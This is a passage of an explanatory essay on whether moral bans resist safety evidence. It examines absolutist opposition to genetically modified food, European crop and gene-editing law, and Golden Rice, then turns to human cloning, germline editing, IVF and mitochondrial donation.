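Participants also read about people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Anger did not distinguish absolutists from other opponents once the researchers accounted for disgust. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked about fishing that kills dolphins, which 72 percent of people opposed absolutely. In that case, anger distinguished absolutists from other opponents and disgust did not. Scott and colleagues conclude that disgust is particularly connected with modified food, perhaps because people see it as unnatural or contaminating.

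In three of the four stories, people were more disgusted when the eater didn't know the food was modified. The researchers had not expected this, and suspect that people were reacting to deception by food companies.

The same team later extended the work to Europe. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France*, report on 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from three countries. The shares of opponents who were consequence-insensitive match those in the team's conference presentation, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), so the survey responses probably date from 2019 or earlier. The conference slides give the breakdown for each full sample.

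| Country | Not opposed | Opposed, but might accept it for large benefits and small risks | Opposed whatever the benefits and risks | Consequence-insensitive share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

Taken literally, these answers mean that more than half of Americans and five in six French people hold views that no safety study could change.

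### Whether absolutists mean what they say

In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016), who hold that perceived harm drives moral judgment, reanalyzed the American data and concluded that absolutists do care about harm. Among the 366 absolutists, perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions with a coefficient of 0.56, while the coefficient for disgust was only 0.08 and not statistically significant. Gray and Schein calculated that risk explained more than 30 times as much of the variation in support as disgust did. Risk also predicted support more strongly among absolutists than among other people, for whom the coefficient was 0.41.

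Critics think the survey question is misleading because people can't seriously imagine the situation it describes. Someone who believes modified food causes cancer may agree that it should be banned "no matter what" without imagining a world where it is harmless.

The original researchers replied that they had never claimed absolutists see no harm. They used the term for people who refuse a trade-off, often because they think the harm is terrible. They also objected to the figure of 30. Gray and Schein had squared the coefficients, which works only if risk and disgust are unrelated. People who are disgusted by modified food also tend to think it is risky, and squaring attributes nearly all the overlap to risk. With this corrected and the full sample used, risk explained about 30 percent of the variation and disgust 8 percent, a ratio of just under 4 to 1.

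Perceived risk is therefore the better predictor of support for restrictions in both sides' calculations. That doesn't establish whether people believed in the danger before they objected or came to believe in it afterward, as voters in the 2012 election study did.

A later paper, *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, tested the survey question in five studies. It reports that most apparent absolutists either misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer, almost no absolutists remained. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to accept it in that world.

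This is strong evidence against reading the surveys literally. But a person who cannot imagine that modified food is safe may be as hard to persuade in practice as one who objects on principle. Excluding such people makes sense when counting moral absolutists, but not when predicting how the public will react to the next safety report.

Inbar has since moved partway toward the critics' position. Inbar and Waldhof (2022), in *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, surveyed 3,025 Germans and again found that a large majority of opponents called risks and benefits irrelevant. But many of these opponents gave answers to follow-up questions that were inconsistent with an unconditional ban. Inbar and Waldhof conclude that people who say consequences don't matter are expressing a strong moral belief, not literally endorsing a policy.

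Jauernig and colleagues also gave German supporters three statements that mirrored the ones given to opponents. One said that engineered food plants should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. On average, supporters agreed with 1.42 of their three statements, while opponents agreed with 2.29 of theirs. Presumably very few supporters want shops to sell poisonous food, so those who agreed were probably showing which side they were on, and some opponents probably were too.

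### What people mean by disgust

Researchers also disagree about the emotion behind the opposition, since people who call something "disgusting" may not mean that it makes them feel sick. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, therefore surveyed 130 students twice, three weeks apart, about seven unpleasant scenes, such as a cockroach running across the floor. In one survey, the students rated how "disgusting" each scene was. In the other, they rated specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, disapproval and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second survey, they answered a seemingly unrelated one about modified food and other technologies.

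Students who gave higher "disgusting" ratings were more likely to favor absolute restrictions on modified food, with a correlation of 0.25, but a tendency to feel nausea had almost no relationship with their views. Feeling creeped out, which the students understood as unease about a possible threat, was the only specific reaction that independently predicted absolutism. It also predicted absolute opposition to the survey's two non-food technologies, nuclear power and stem cell research.

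Inbar and Scott objected that disgust does not require nausea, and that nausea was an especially odd measure for scenes unrelated to eating. They also presented new data in which disgust was the main feeling people had about modified food. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, answered that most scientists define disgust by nausea and the urge to reject food. In their own new data, people thinking about modified food mostly felt worry and suspicion, and almost nobody felt disgust in this narrower sense.

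The disagreement is partly about a word, but the answer affects how much safety evidence might change people's reactions. Someone who feels sick at the thought of a modified apple may still feel sick after reading a good safety study. Unease about an unknown threat should be easier to reduce, because people can learn more about the threat. The evidence for unease is suggestive at best, because it comes from a small group of students at one university.

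### What changes minds

Scott and colleagues tried persuasion in a pilot study with 355 people recruited online. Participants rated ten arguments for modified food, including preventing blindness and hunger among the world's poor, either before or after answering the question about prohibition. Absolute opposition was 29 percent among those who read the arguments first and 35 percent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

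In the test they presented in 2019, Inbar and colleagues compared several kinds of argument and counted how many absolutists changed their minds:

- 31 percent after an argument that countered their moral objection
- 18 percent after one about naturalness
- 15 percent after safety information
- 9 percent after one about playing God

The moral counterargument was about twice as effective as safety information, which fits the idea that people with moral objections want moral answers. Still, more than two thirds of them did not change their answers in response to it, and 15 percent did change their answers when given safety information, even though they had said that small risks would make no difference to them. The slides give no sample sizes and no figure for people who saw no argument, some of whom might also have changed their answers. The full study is probably the 2022 working paper on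 changing absolutist opposition listed in Inbar's *Curriculum Vitae*, which does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

Messages can also backfire. The American Marketing Association's *Against the Grain* (2019) summarizes three studies in which people with weak objections became more favorable after messages about safety or benefits, while strong opponents sometimes became less favorable. Messages about benefits provoked less of this reaction than others did. The research on sacred values suggests the opposite, that stressing benefits should offend people more than stressing safety. Perhaps a benefit such as better nutrition doesn't seem like a bribe the way an offer of cash for land does. Or perhaps telling people a crop is safe reminds them of the possible danger.

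Teaching people how the technology works seems more promising. Americans in an older survey averaged 60.8 percent on four true-or-false questions about biotechnology, when guessing would give 50 percent. A 2019 study cited by Jauernig and colleagues found that extreme opponents of modified food knew the least about genetics but thought they knew the most. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues report four studies in which knowledge of the technology independently predicted less skepticism, and conclude that increasing this knowledge makes attitudes more positive. Explaining what a gene is, even without mentioning safety, may make the food seem less strange, which would help if unease is the main problem.

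Labels may help for a similar reason. Vermont briefly required labels on modified food in 2016, until a federal law replaced the state's. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country and estimated that the labels reduced opposition in the state by about 19 percent. Food companies had feared that labels would look like warnings. The labels let shoppers choose and removed the secrecy that seems to have bothered people in Scott and colleagues' stories, without giving any new evidence about safety. Vermont is one small state, so other places might react differently.

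### How European law changed its reasons

European governments stopped approving new modified crops in 1998. The following year, five of them said they would block approvals until the European Union had rules for labeling modified products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU passed those rules in 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004. The EU could meet the governments' condition without any new finding about safety.

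The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that six member countries had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The six countries could not claim that the science was too incomplete to assess the crops, because the EU's own scientific advisers had already assessed them. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops are safe.

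The bans had little scientific support, but the governments that wanted them kept pressing for them. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that a country could ban the growing of a modified crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, as long as these did not contradict the EU's safety assessment. More than half of the member countries used this power. EU farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

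Governments thus kept a restriction they had defended as protection from a hazard, even after they no longer had to show that the hazard existed. The restriction isn't necessarily a moral one, since damage to organic farms or rural incomes can also be measured. But evidence that modified maize is safe to eat is no longer relevant to most of the legal reasons for banning it.

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the strict rules for genetically modified organisms. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament adopted a law that relaxes those rules for gene-edited plants. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) identifies the law as Regulation 2026/1388.

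The law creates two categories. Plants will count as conventional once officials verify that they have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants with more extensive changes still need a risk assessment and an authorization. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides be kept out of the first category. The rules will apply two years after the law takes effect, so around mid-2028. Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out that organic farmers still cannot use the plants, and that the law provides no similar route for edited animals or microbes.

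The reform moves toward judging a plant by its final genetic makeup instead of the method used to make it. That is closer to how a risk-based restriction should work, because two plants with the same DNA should be equally safe. But the EU still restricts crops with genes from other species, though these crops have the longest safety record. It has exempted the plants that look most like ordinary ones, and someone who dislikes mixing species can accept this without changing their mind. Other opponents do not accept it. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), a statement published on the day of the vote, complains that Parliament abolished minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector.

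### Golden Rice

Most modified crops help farmers control weeds or insects, but scientists designed Golden Rice to help the people who eat it. Its added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Many poor children get too little vitamin A, and the deficiency can blind or kill them. Researchers developed the rice as a humanitarian project, so opponents cannot object that it exists to make money for a seed company.

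Opponents have campaigned against golden rice, which was engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. In 2016, 110 Nobel laureates asked Greenpeace to stop, and Jauernig and colleagues report that the number later grew to 158. The laureates presented the choice as one between children's lives and a dislike of modified food. According to the research on sacred values, this kind of tragic trade-off should weaken a taboo, but Greenpeace did not accept that it faced one. It argued that varied diets and existing vitamin programs were better ways to prevent the deficiency.

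In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. Farmers' groups and Greenpeace challenged the approval, and in April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked it. The court relied on the precautionary principle and on disagreement among scientists about safety. It ordered commercial growing to stop until government agencies submitted proof that the rice was safe and that they had followed the law.

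The court's halt is formally a risk-based restriction with a condition for lifting it. But Philippine regulators had already assessed and approved the rice, and the court did not say how much more proof would be enough. As long as some scientists disagree, opponents can argue that the condition remains unmet. Like a delay in approving a drug, the halt may lead to deaths, though how many is uncertain because few people have eaten the rice regularly.

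### Companies, trade and the missing benefit

Opposition may also have lasted for reasons other than moral conviction. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, a 2015 review, lists worries about patents, small farmers and global inequality, and *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?* examines similar suspicions about gene-edited crops in the United States and Canada. Safety studies don't address the concern that a few companies have too much control over seeds.

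Distrust of companies can't explain all of the opposition, as the resistance to Golden Rice shows. In Scott and colleagues' survey, trust in companies and other institutions did not predict support for restrictions once the analysis controlled for perceived risk. However, distrust of a company may lead people to think its products are riskier, so controlling for perceived risk could hide much of the effect of distrust.

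Trade protection may have helped keep the European rules in place. Bans on growing modified crops cost organic farmers nothing and protect their fields from stray pollen, so these farmers could plausibly be the bootleggers in Yandle's theory. But the EU allows imports of modified soy, and European livestock farmers feed large amounts of it to their animals. This exception would be strange if the rules were mainly meant to keep out foreign crops. It makes more sense if governments restrict modified crops mostly where doing so costs little.

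The simplest explanation may be that the crops offered consumers no real benefit. A European shopper gains almost nothing from maize that is easier to grow, so even a very small chance of harm is reason enough to avoid it. The shopper needs no moral objection, and learning that the risk was ten times smaller would give them no reason to switch. Perceived benefits did not predict support for restrictions in Scott and colleagues' survey, but that may be because few people had been offered a modified food they had reason to want.

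Since the 1980s, people with diabetes have injected human insulin made by genetically modified microbes, and the public has hardly objected, even though the same technique alarmed scientists in the 1970s. This may be because patients need insulin, while shoppers can easily do without modified maize. But people may also feel differently about food and farmland than about drugs, so this comparison can't establish that benefits alone explain the difference. A modified food that European consumers badly wanted would be a better test.

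## Whether the bans on human cloning and germline editing withstand evidence

Bans on reproductive technology face a kind of pressure that the crop rules never did, because many couples badly want a healthy child who is genetically their own, while European shoppers can easily do without modified maize. Even so, the bans on human cloning and germline editing have both lasted for decades. This may be because evidence can't affect them, or only because the evidence has not yet gone against them.

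### Cloning: a ban with few people pushing against it

In June 1997 the US bioethics commission asked for a temporary ban on cloning children because it considered the technique unsafe. That November UNESCO declared reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity, and the Council of Europe soon took the same position in a treaty. Most lawmakers then chose bans with no end date. Britain passed one in 2001, within weeks of a court ruling that its embryo law did not cover clones. California made its temporary ban permanent in 2002, and Canada adopted a ban in 2004. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant a cloned or edited human embryo.

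Countries at the United Nations tried and failed to agree on a treaty against human cloning, although almost none defended cloning children. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to forbid cloning embryos for research as well, and Britain and several others refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asked governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Many countries voted no to protect research, so the vote understates opposition to cloning children.

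Scientists in China have since cloned monkeys by the method that produced Dolly.

| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, long-tailed macaques, from fetal cells | 79 | 21 | Two healthy infants |
| 2018, long-tailed macaques, from adult cells | 181 | 42 | Two infants, both of which soon died |
| 2024, rhesus macaque, from fetal cells | 11 | 7 | One healthy male, alive after two years |

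Adult cells matter most for human cloning because someone who wanted to copy a living person would have to start with them. To get the 2024 result, the researchers also had to replace the cells that would have formed the clone's placenta with cells from an ordinary IVF embryo. Cloning is still far from meeting Greely's 2002 standard, that it should prove about as safe in other mammals as ordinary reproduction or IVF.

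The ban on human cloning has lasted twenty-nine years, but whether it would survive evidence that cloning is safe is still untested. People who oppose cloning because it is dangerous have had no reason to change their minds, so they can't be distinguished from people who would oppose it even if it were safe. Demand is also small, since IVF and donated eggs or sperm already help most people who can't have children without treatment, so there has been little pressure to lift the ban.

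American opinion on human cloning has barely changed. According to Gallup's *America: Human and Animal Cloning* (2005), 9 percent of Americans thought cloning humans was morally acceptable and 87 percent thought it was wrong. In Gallup's 2012 poll the figures were 10 and 86 percent. In May 2026 Gallup still found human cloning among the least accepted of the 20 behaviors it tracks.

The figures for animal cloning are more informative, because people have some experience with cloned animals. Companies now clone livestock and pets, and in 2008 US regulators concluded that food from cloned cattle, pigs and goats was safe. Yet the share of Americans who find animal cloning acceptable fell from 35 percent in 2005 to a record low of 27 percent in 2026. Neither the safety finding nor familiarity seems to have raised acceptance. But part of the latest drop may have little to do with cloning, because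 acceptance of birth control and gambling also reached record lows that year.

### From "never" to "not until safe"

In 1997 the Council of Europe opened the Oviedo Convention, the treaty on medicine and human rights to which it later added its cloning ban. The convention's rule on germline editing, as quoted by BioEdge, forbids interventions whose "aim" is to change the DNA that a person's descendants inherit. A cancer treatment that happens to alter a patient's sperm does not break this rule, even though the patient's children might inherit the damage. If the drafters had cared only about risk to descendants, they would have had little reason to distinguish intended changes from side effects.

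No country allows germline editing, and 70 have laws against it, according to The Guardian (2026). The United States blocks it indirectly. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a rider to the annual budget that forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider any application for a trial involving embryos with heritable changes, however strong the safety data. Without the agency's permission, a trial would be illegal. Like a one-year sunset clause, the rider lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the rider, but legislators restored it within weeks.

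Scientists proposed a different, voluntary restriction on editing human embryos. In 2012 researchers introduced CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that made editing DNA cheap and fairly accurate. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes how 18 people, mostly biologists, met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss its use in human embryos. Some of them had led the effort on recombinant DNA forty years earlier, and they deliberately followed that example. The group asked colleagues not to edit embryos for pregnancies while laboratory research on safety continued.

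That December, the organizers of an international summit in Washington wanted no clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favor, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. The first condition is typical for lifting a risk-based restriction. The second gives moral objectors something close to a veto, because they can prevent a consensus by continuing to object.

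The second condition soon weakened. In 2017 the US National Academies suggested that germline editing might one day be permissible for certain serious diseases, and did not call for a ban or a moratorium. *Just Say No to Editing Human Embryos for Reproduction* called this a "dramatic break" with the earlier idea of a ban. In 2018 the organizers of a second summit announced that it was time to define a rigorous pathway toward trials, as *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* recounts with disapproval. An international commission published detailed conditions in 2020.

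Paul Martin and Ilke Turkmendag, who study the politics of genetics in Britain, traced this change in a 2021 article. In the 1980s, official bodies treated the genetic engineering of future generations as illegitimate and associated it with eugenics. By 2020, expert bodies in Britain and the United States regarded it as acceptable in principle for serious inherited diseases, provided it was safe. Martin and Turkmendag attribute the shift to mutually reinforcing changes in technology, institutions and the way people talked about editing, rather than to any single discovery. The shift came before favorable evidence about editing embryos, since the best evidence in 2020 was discouraging.

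The sociologist John Evans gives a longer explanation in *Playing God?* (2002). He describes how theologians and scientists in the 1960s argued about ends, such as whether people should direct their own evolution at all. Government advisory commissions later took over much of the debate. Commissions in a pluralist country need reasons that citizens of any religion can accept, so their bioethicists relied on a few general principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's choices. The debate gradually shifted from whether to redesign human beings to whether a procedure was safe and the patient had agreed to it. Scientists were comfortable with this, partly because it left them a large say in the answer.

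If Evans is right, a moral prohibition can turn into a risk-based restriction without anyone refuting the moral argument. The ban then remains for a while because of the risks, but better data can end it. Kass had made the same complaint about the US commission's temporary cloning ban.

More charitably, members of these commissions may have considered the moral arguments and decided that sparing a child a terrible disease outweighed them. A change in the official reason can't show which of these happened. This change also took place mainly among expert advisers, and most of the laws stayed the same. Some politicians still want a permanent ban. In a text from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, members accept that the technology is not yet safe, but call the push toward clinical use unacceptable "now and in the future" and ask for a total prohibition.

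### What laboratories can find out

Scientists do not know whether an editing tool will change only the intended DNA, or what even a perfect edit will do to a person over a lifetime. Guttinger separates these two unknowns.

Researchers can study errors in embryo editing safely, because the editing happens within hours or days of fertilization and they need not implant the embryo. CRISPR-Cas9 finds its target with a guide, a short piece of RNA that matches the DNA sequence to be cut. The match doesn't have to be perfect, so the tool sometimes cuts a similar sequence elsewhere. Such an *off-target edit* could disable a healthy gene. If the tool acts after the embryo has begun copying its DNA, some cells carry the edit and others don't. This is called *mosaicism*, and a child with it might still develop the disease the edit was supposed to prevent.

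The intended cut can do damage too. In an experiment published in 2020, Dieter Egli of Columbia University and his colleagues used CRISPR to cut out a mutation that causes blindness in embryos that carried it. About half of the embryos failed to repair the cut properly, and some lost the entire chromosome. Egli told the *New York Times* that the consequences were "absolutely catastrophic" (Zimmer, 2026).

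In June 2026 Egli's group reported much better results with *base editing*, which cuts only one of DNA's two strands and changes a single letter. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes edits to a gene that affects cholesterol and to a pair of genes for a form of hemoglobin that normally declines after birth.

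| Problem | Result with base editing |
|---|---|
| Large deletions at the target | None in samples from 40 embryos |
| Damage to the targeted chromosomes | None in 117 cells |
| Off-target edits, hemoglobin guide | At 11 of 14 suspected sites |
| Off-target edits, cholesterol guide | At 1 of 121 suspected sites, and in under 1 percent of the DNA there |
| Mosaicism | In 7 of 9 embryos |
| Development | All 19 embryos stopped early when the editor went in as RNA; about a third developed normally when it went in as protein |

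Progress of this kind loosens risk-based restrictions. The catastrophic damage did not appear, and the difference between the two guides suggests that choosing guides carefully could avoid most off-target edits. However, the sample is small. By the rule of three, finding no large deletions in 40 embryos is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 7 percent.

Mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit, is hard to rule out before implantation. Fertility doctors usually test an embryo by removing a few cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta. Those cells may have the edit while the cells that form the child lack it. Researchers can be sure only by taking the whole embryo apart, which destroys it. Jerabek and colleagues think editing would have to happen earlier, about 5 to 12 hours after fertilization, and they call clinical use premature.

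The second uncertainty is more serious. Guttinger argues that the comparison with Asilomar fails here. The organizers there relied on first containing the modified bacteria and then studying them in containment to find out whether they were dangerous. Scientists can easily contain an edited embryo by not implanting it. But an edit might affect puberty, fertility or aging, and researchers can see those effects only in someone who has grown up with it. Testing the edit's safety therefore requires the dangerous step of implanting the embryo. It also mattered at Asilomar that nobody minded what happened to the bacteria, whereas a bad edit could harm the future child.

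Animal studies can help, but Guttinger points out that regulators do not approve an ordinary medicine without human trials. In a second base-editing study from June 2026, a team led by the University of Cambridge blocked a gene called NANOG in human embryos, which mainly affected the cells that form the body. In mice, losing this gene also disrupts the yolk sac, so results in animals do not always hold in humans. The philosopher Bryan Cwik adds that some effects might appear only in the grandchildren. According to BioEdge's *NEJM debates repairing human germlines*, he believes trials would need monitoring across generations, which depends on the cooperation of descendants who never agreed to take part.

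Guttinger (2020) observes in *Editing the reactive genome* that many people who reject a permanent ban expect scientists to make editing safe before putting anyone at risk. If his earlier argument is right, that expectation is mistaken, and somebody will eventually have to accept a risk on a child's behalf. The first uses of IVF and organ transplants also went ahead before their safety was established, so the argument doesn't show that nobody should ever take such a risk. But it does mean that the condition for lifting a ban has to be something like "the remaining risk is acceptable" rather than literally "editing is safe", and that brings back the moral disagreement the safety standard was supposed to avoid.

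### The scientist who did not wait

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 so that they would resist HIV. A court later disclosed a third child. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

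Governments tightened the prohibition on germline editing after He Jiankui's experiment, and China's 2021 criminal law was one result. The first healthy IVF babies, by contrast, had weakened opposition to IVF. There are several likely reasons for the difference. The children's father had HIV, but clinics already had a way to keep him from passing it on, so the children did not need the edit. He Jiankui also worked in secret. His own data suggested that the edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and that the embryos were mosaic.

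No independent researcher has published an examination of the three children, and their births don't show that embryo editing is safe. Even if all three are healthy, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 63 percent, and a harm that begins at age forty would not have appeared yet. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that some people nonetheless take the births as a demonstration that it is safe, because no problems have been reported.

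Critics of He Jiankui disagreed about what he had done wrong. According to BioEdge's *Singer and Savulescu back germline editing*, the philosophers Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu blamed him for exposing the children to risk but saw nothing wrong with gene editing itself. Caplan (2019) condemned the work in *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, but also asked for a rigorous framework in case germline editing could be justified. The seemingly unanimous opposition of 2018 therefore included people who would drop their objections if the procedure became safe.

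Most of the later calls for moratoria came from this conditional camp. In 2019 a group that included Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause in 1974, asked countries to forbid clinical germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. In 2025 two professional societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry alliance called for ten years, according to Telegraft Hub's *Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, defend the same period, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical problems. Companies that treat existing patients also have a commercial reason to distance themselves from embryo editing, since a scandal over edited babies could damage their products' reputation.

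### Companies that want to meet the burden of proof

In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler responded to Egli's results by asking for a temporary moratorium. Others objected to the experiment itself. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories and that the Columbia team might have broken it. Egli replied that the first goal of the work was knowledge. Emily Packard Dawson, a bioethics researcher, argues that such research is not neutral, because making it easier to edit several genes at once also makes it easier to imagine engineering traits that depend on many genes.

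Several entrepreneurs want to go further. In 2025 Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, telling NPR (2025) that its mission was to end genetic disease. The company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what Tie called a conflict between its founders (Undark, 2026). She then started Origin Genomics. Its launch statement describes it as purely a research company that will move forward "only when safety thresholds are met", but doesn't specify the thresholds. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September Tie aimed to prove that the potential benefits outweigh the risks. *Build-A-Baby*, from Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, reports that another company, Preventive, was looking for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates.

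These companies have accepted the burden of proof, which suits them because they can win with data if the only question is whether benefits exceed risks. But people who think germline editing is wrong in itself would have no reason to change their minds because of that data, and the FDA could not consider it under the current rider.

In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (November 2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan make a different argument against the prohibition. They argue that new molecular ways of reversing an edit undermine the longstanding ethical case against heritable changes. The argument has some force, because people have often justified treating the germline differently by saying that a mistake would pass to every later generation. If descendants could undo the edit, the possible harm would be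 much smaller.

But the first edited child would still have to live with the mistake, and so might others before anyone noticed it. Reversing it would take another genetic intervention, with its own risk of error. Reversibility also doesn't answer the objection from dignity, since someone who thinks parents shouldn't design their children would still object even if the grandchildren could undo the design. Sykora and Caplan's argument is most persuasive to people who oppose germline editing because of its risks.

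### Inequality, consent and eugenics

Opponents say that safety would leave the most important objections standing. Three come up repeatedly, and evidence bears on them to different degrees.

The objection that germline editing would worsen inequality is largely a prediction. If only rich parents can buy edits, their children may gain biological advantages on top of social ones. A government could reduce that danger by paying for treatment or by limiting edits to serious diseases, and researchers could check who was receiving them. The objection would weaken if a government succeeded, though opponents may well doubt that any would.

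The consent objection is that the edited child and all later descendants never agreed to the change. Defenders of germline editing reply that no child agrees to be conceived, and that parents already make momentous decisions for their children. This reply answers the general objection better than it answers the objection to research without consent. A child born in the first trials would be an experimental subject from conception, and so would that child's own children if Cwik is right about monitoring.

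The eugenics objection is the hardest to classify. Some people fear a return of state programs that sterilized or killed those whom officials considered unfit, which is again a prediction. Others object to the judgment that it would be better to replace some kinds of people with others. Bioethicists interviewed in NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) described the new enthusiasm for editing as today's version of eugenics. Supporters answer that parents who want to spare a child cystic fibrosis are not running a breeding program, and no safety study could settle that disagreement.

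Public support for editing human embryos depends heavily on the purpose. *More Than 50% Support Genome Editing To Stop Severe Diseases, Says Poll* (Sample, 2022) describes a British poll in which 53 percent of respondents supported it to prevent severe conditions such as cystic fibrosis, 36 percent to prevent milder ones such as asthma, and about a fifth to create designer babies. A majority thus supported a use that British law forbids.

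The line between medicine and enhancement may also be less firm than these answers suggest. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,000 people in the United States and China. Most said they were more comfortable testing embryos for a disease than for a trait such as low IQ. When the researchers gave them the test information anyway and asked them to choose an embryo, the distinction largely disappeared from their choices. Choosing among existing embryos is less drastic than editing one, but the result fits Baron and Leshner's finding that people hold some protected values less firmly than they say.

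International rules are another possible answer. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Dawson want scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight. In *A Reset for Bioethics*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut, Evans and colleagues ask for a broader correction of how earlier bodies deliberated. Rules can make editing safer and fairer, but some opponents of germline editing distrust them because they can also make it seem more legitimate.

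### Two moral objections that faded

Such objections can weaken quickly, as they did with IVF. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought making babies this way was against God's will. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing the technique, partly because it wanted studies in primates first. The two men found private money. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978, and a Gallup poll soon afterwards found that 60 percent of Americans approved of IVF.

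One healthy baby is very weak evidence of safety, because by the same arithmetic as before, it is compatible with a rate of harm of up to 95 percent. Louise Brown probably changed minds by giving people an ordinary child to think about instead of a test tube. Her parents' infertility was also a problem that anyone could sympathize with. Regulation can't have caused the change in opinion, because Britain did not pass its law on embryos and fertility treatment until 1990.

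Some objections to IVF remain. The Catholic Church still opposes it, and according to Gallup, Americans widely accept the procedure but divide 49 to 43 percent on whether destroying frozen IVF embryos is morally acceptable. The birth of healthy children dispelled the fear that IVF would produce damaged or unnatural people, but it could not resolve the objection about embryos, which doesn't depend on how healthy the children are.

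Mitochondrial donation came to be accepted in a different way. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Mutations in this DNA can cause fatal diseases. In the method used in Britain, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the parents' fertilized egg into a donor's fertilized egg with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

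Britain's Parliament legalized mitochondrial donation in 2015, with the House of Commons voting 382 to 128. Newcastle researchers reported the first British births in July 2025. Seven women had given birth to eight babies, including a pair of identical twins. All the babies were healthy at birth, with little or no detectable mutant mitochondrial DNA. Parliament had voted ten years earlier, so these births can't explain its decision. Legislators had heard from families such as that of Sharon Bernardi, who lost seven children to mitochondrial disease. They had also received several reviews by an expert panel, and the law required a regulator to approve each case.

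The government also agreed that mitochondrial donation changes the germline, but it defined "genetic modification" as changes to nuclear DNA. This let supporters vote for the procedure while still opposing genetically modified babies. The Parliamentary Assembly's text on a total prohibition likewise covers only the editing of "nuclear DNA". As with the European rules on gene-edited plants, lawmakers changed what the prohibition covered without repealing it.

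| Practice | Sympathetic patients | Healthy children | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Infertile couples | From 1978, before most people approved | Came later |
| Mitochondrial donation in Britain | Families whose children had died | Reported ten years after the vote | Came with approval |
| Germline editing | Few so far | Three births, with no published independent examination | Proposed since 2015; bans remain |
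| Cloning | Very few | None | Bans |

Both accepted practices had sympathetic patients. They turned the dispute into a choice between a moral rule and a suffering family, and tragic trade-offs like this tend to loosen taboos. This explanation is a guess, because there are only two successes to compare. The patients also may not have caused the acceptance, since a safe, useful technique tends to attract both patients and supporters.

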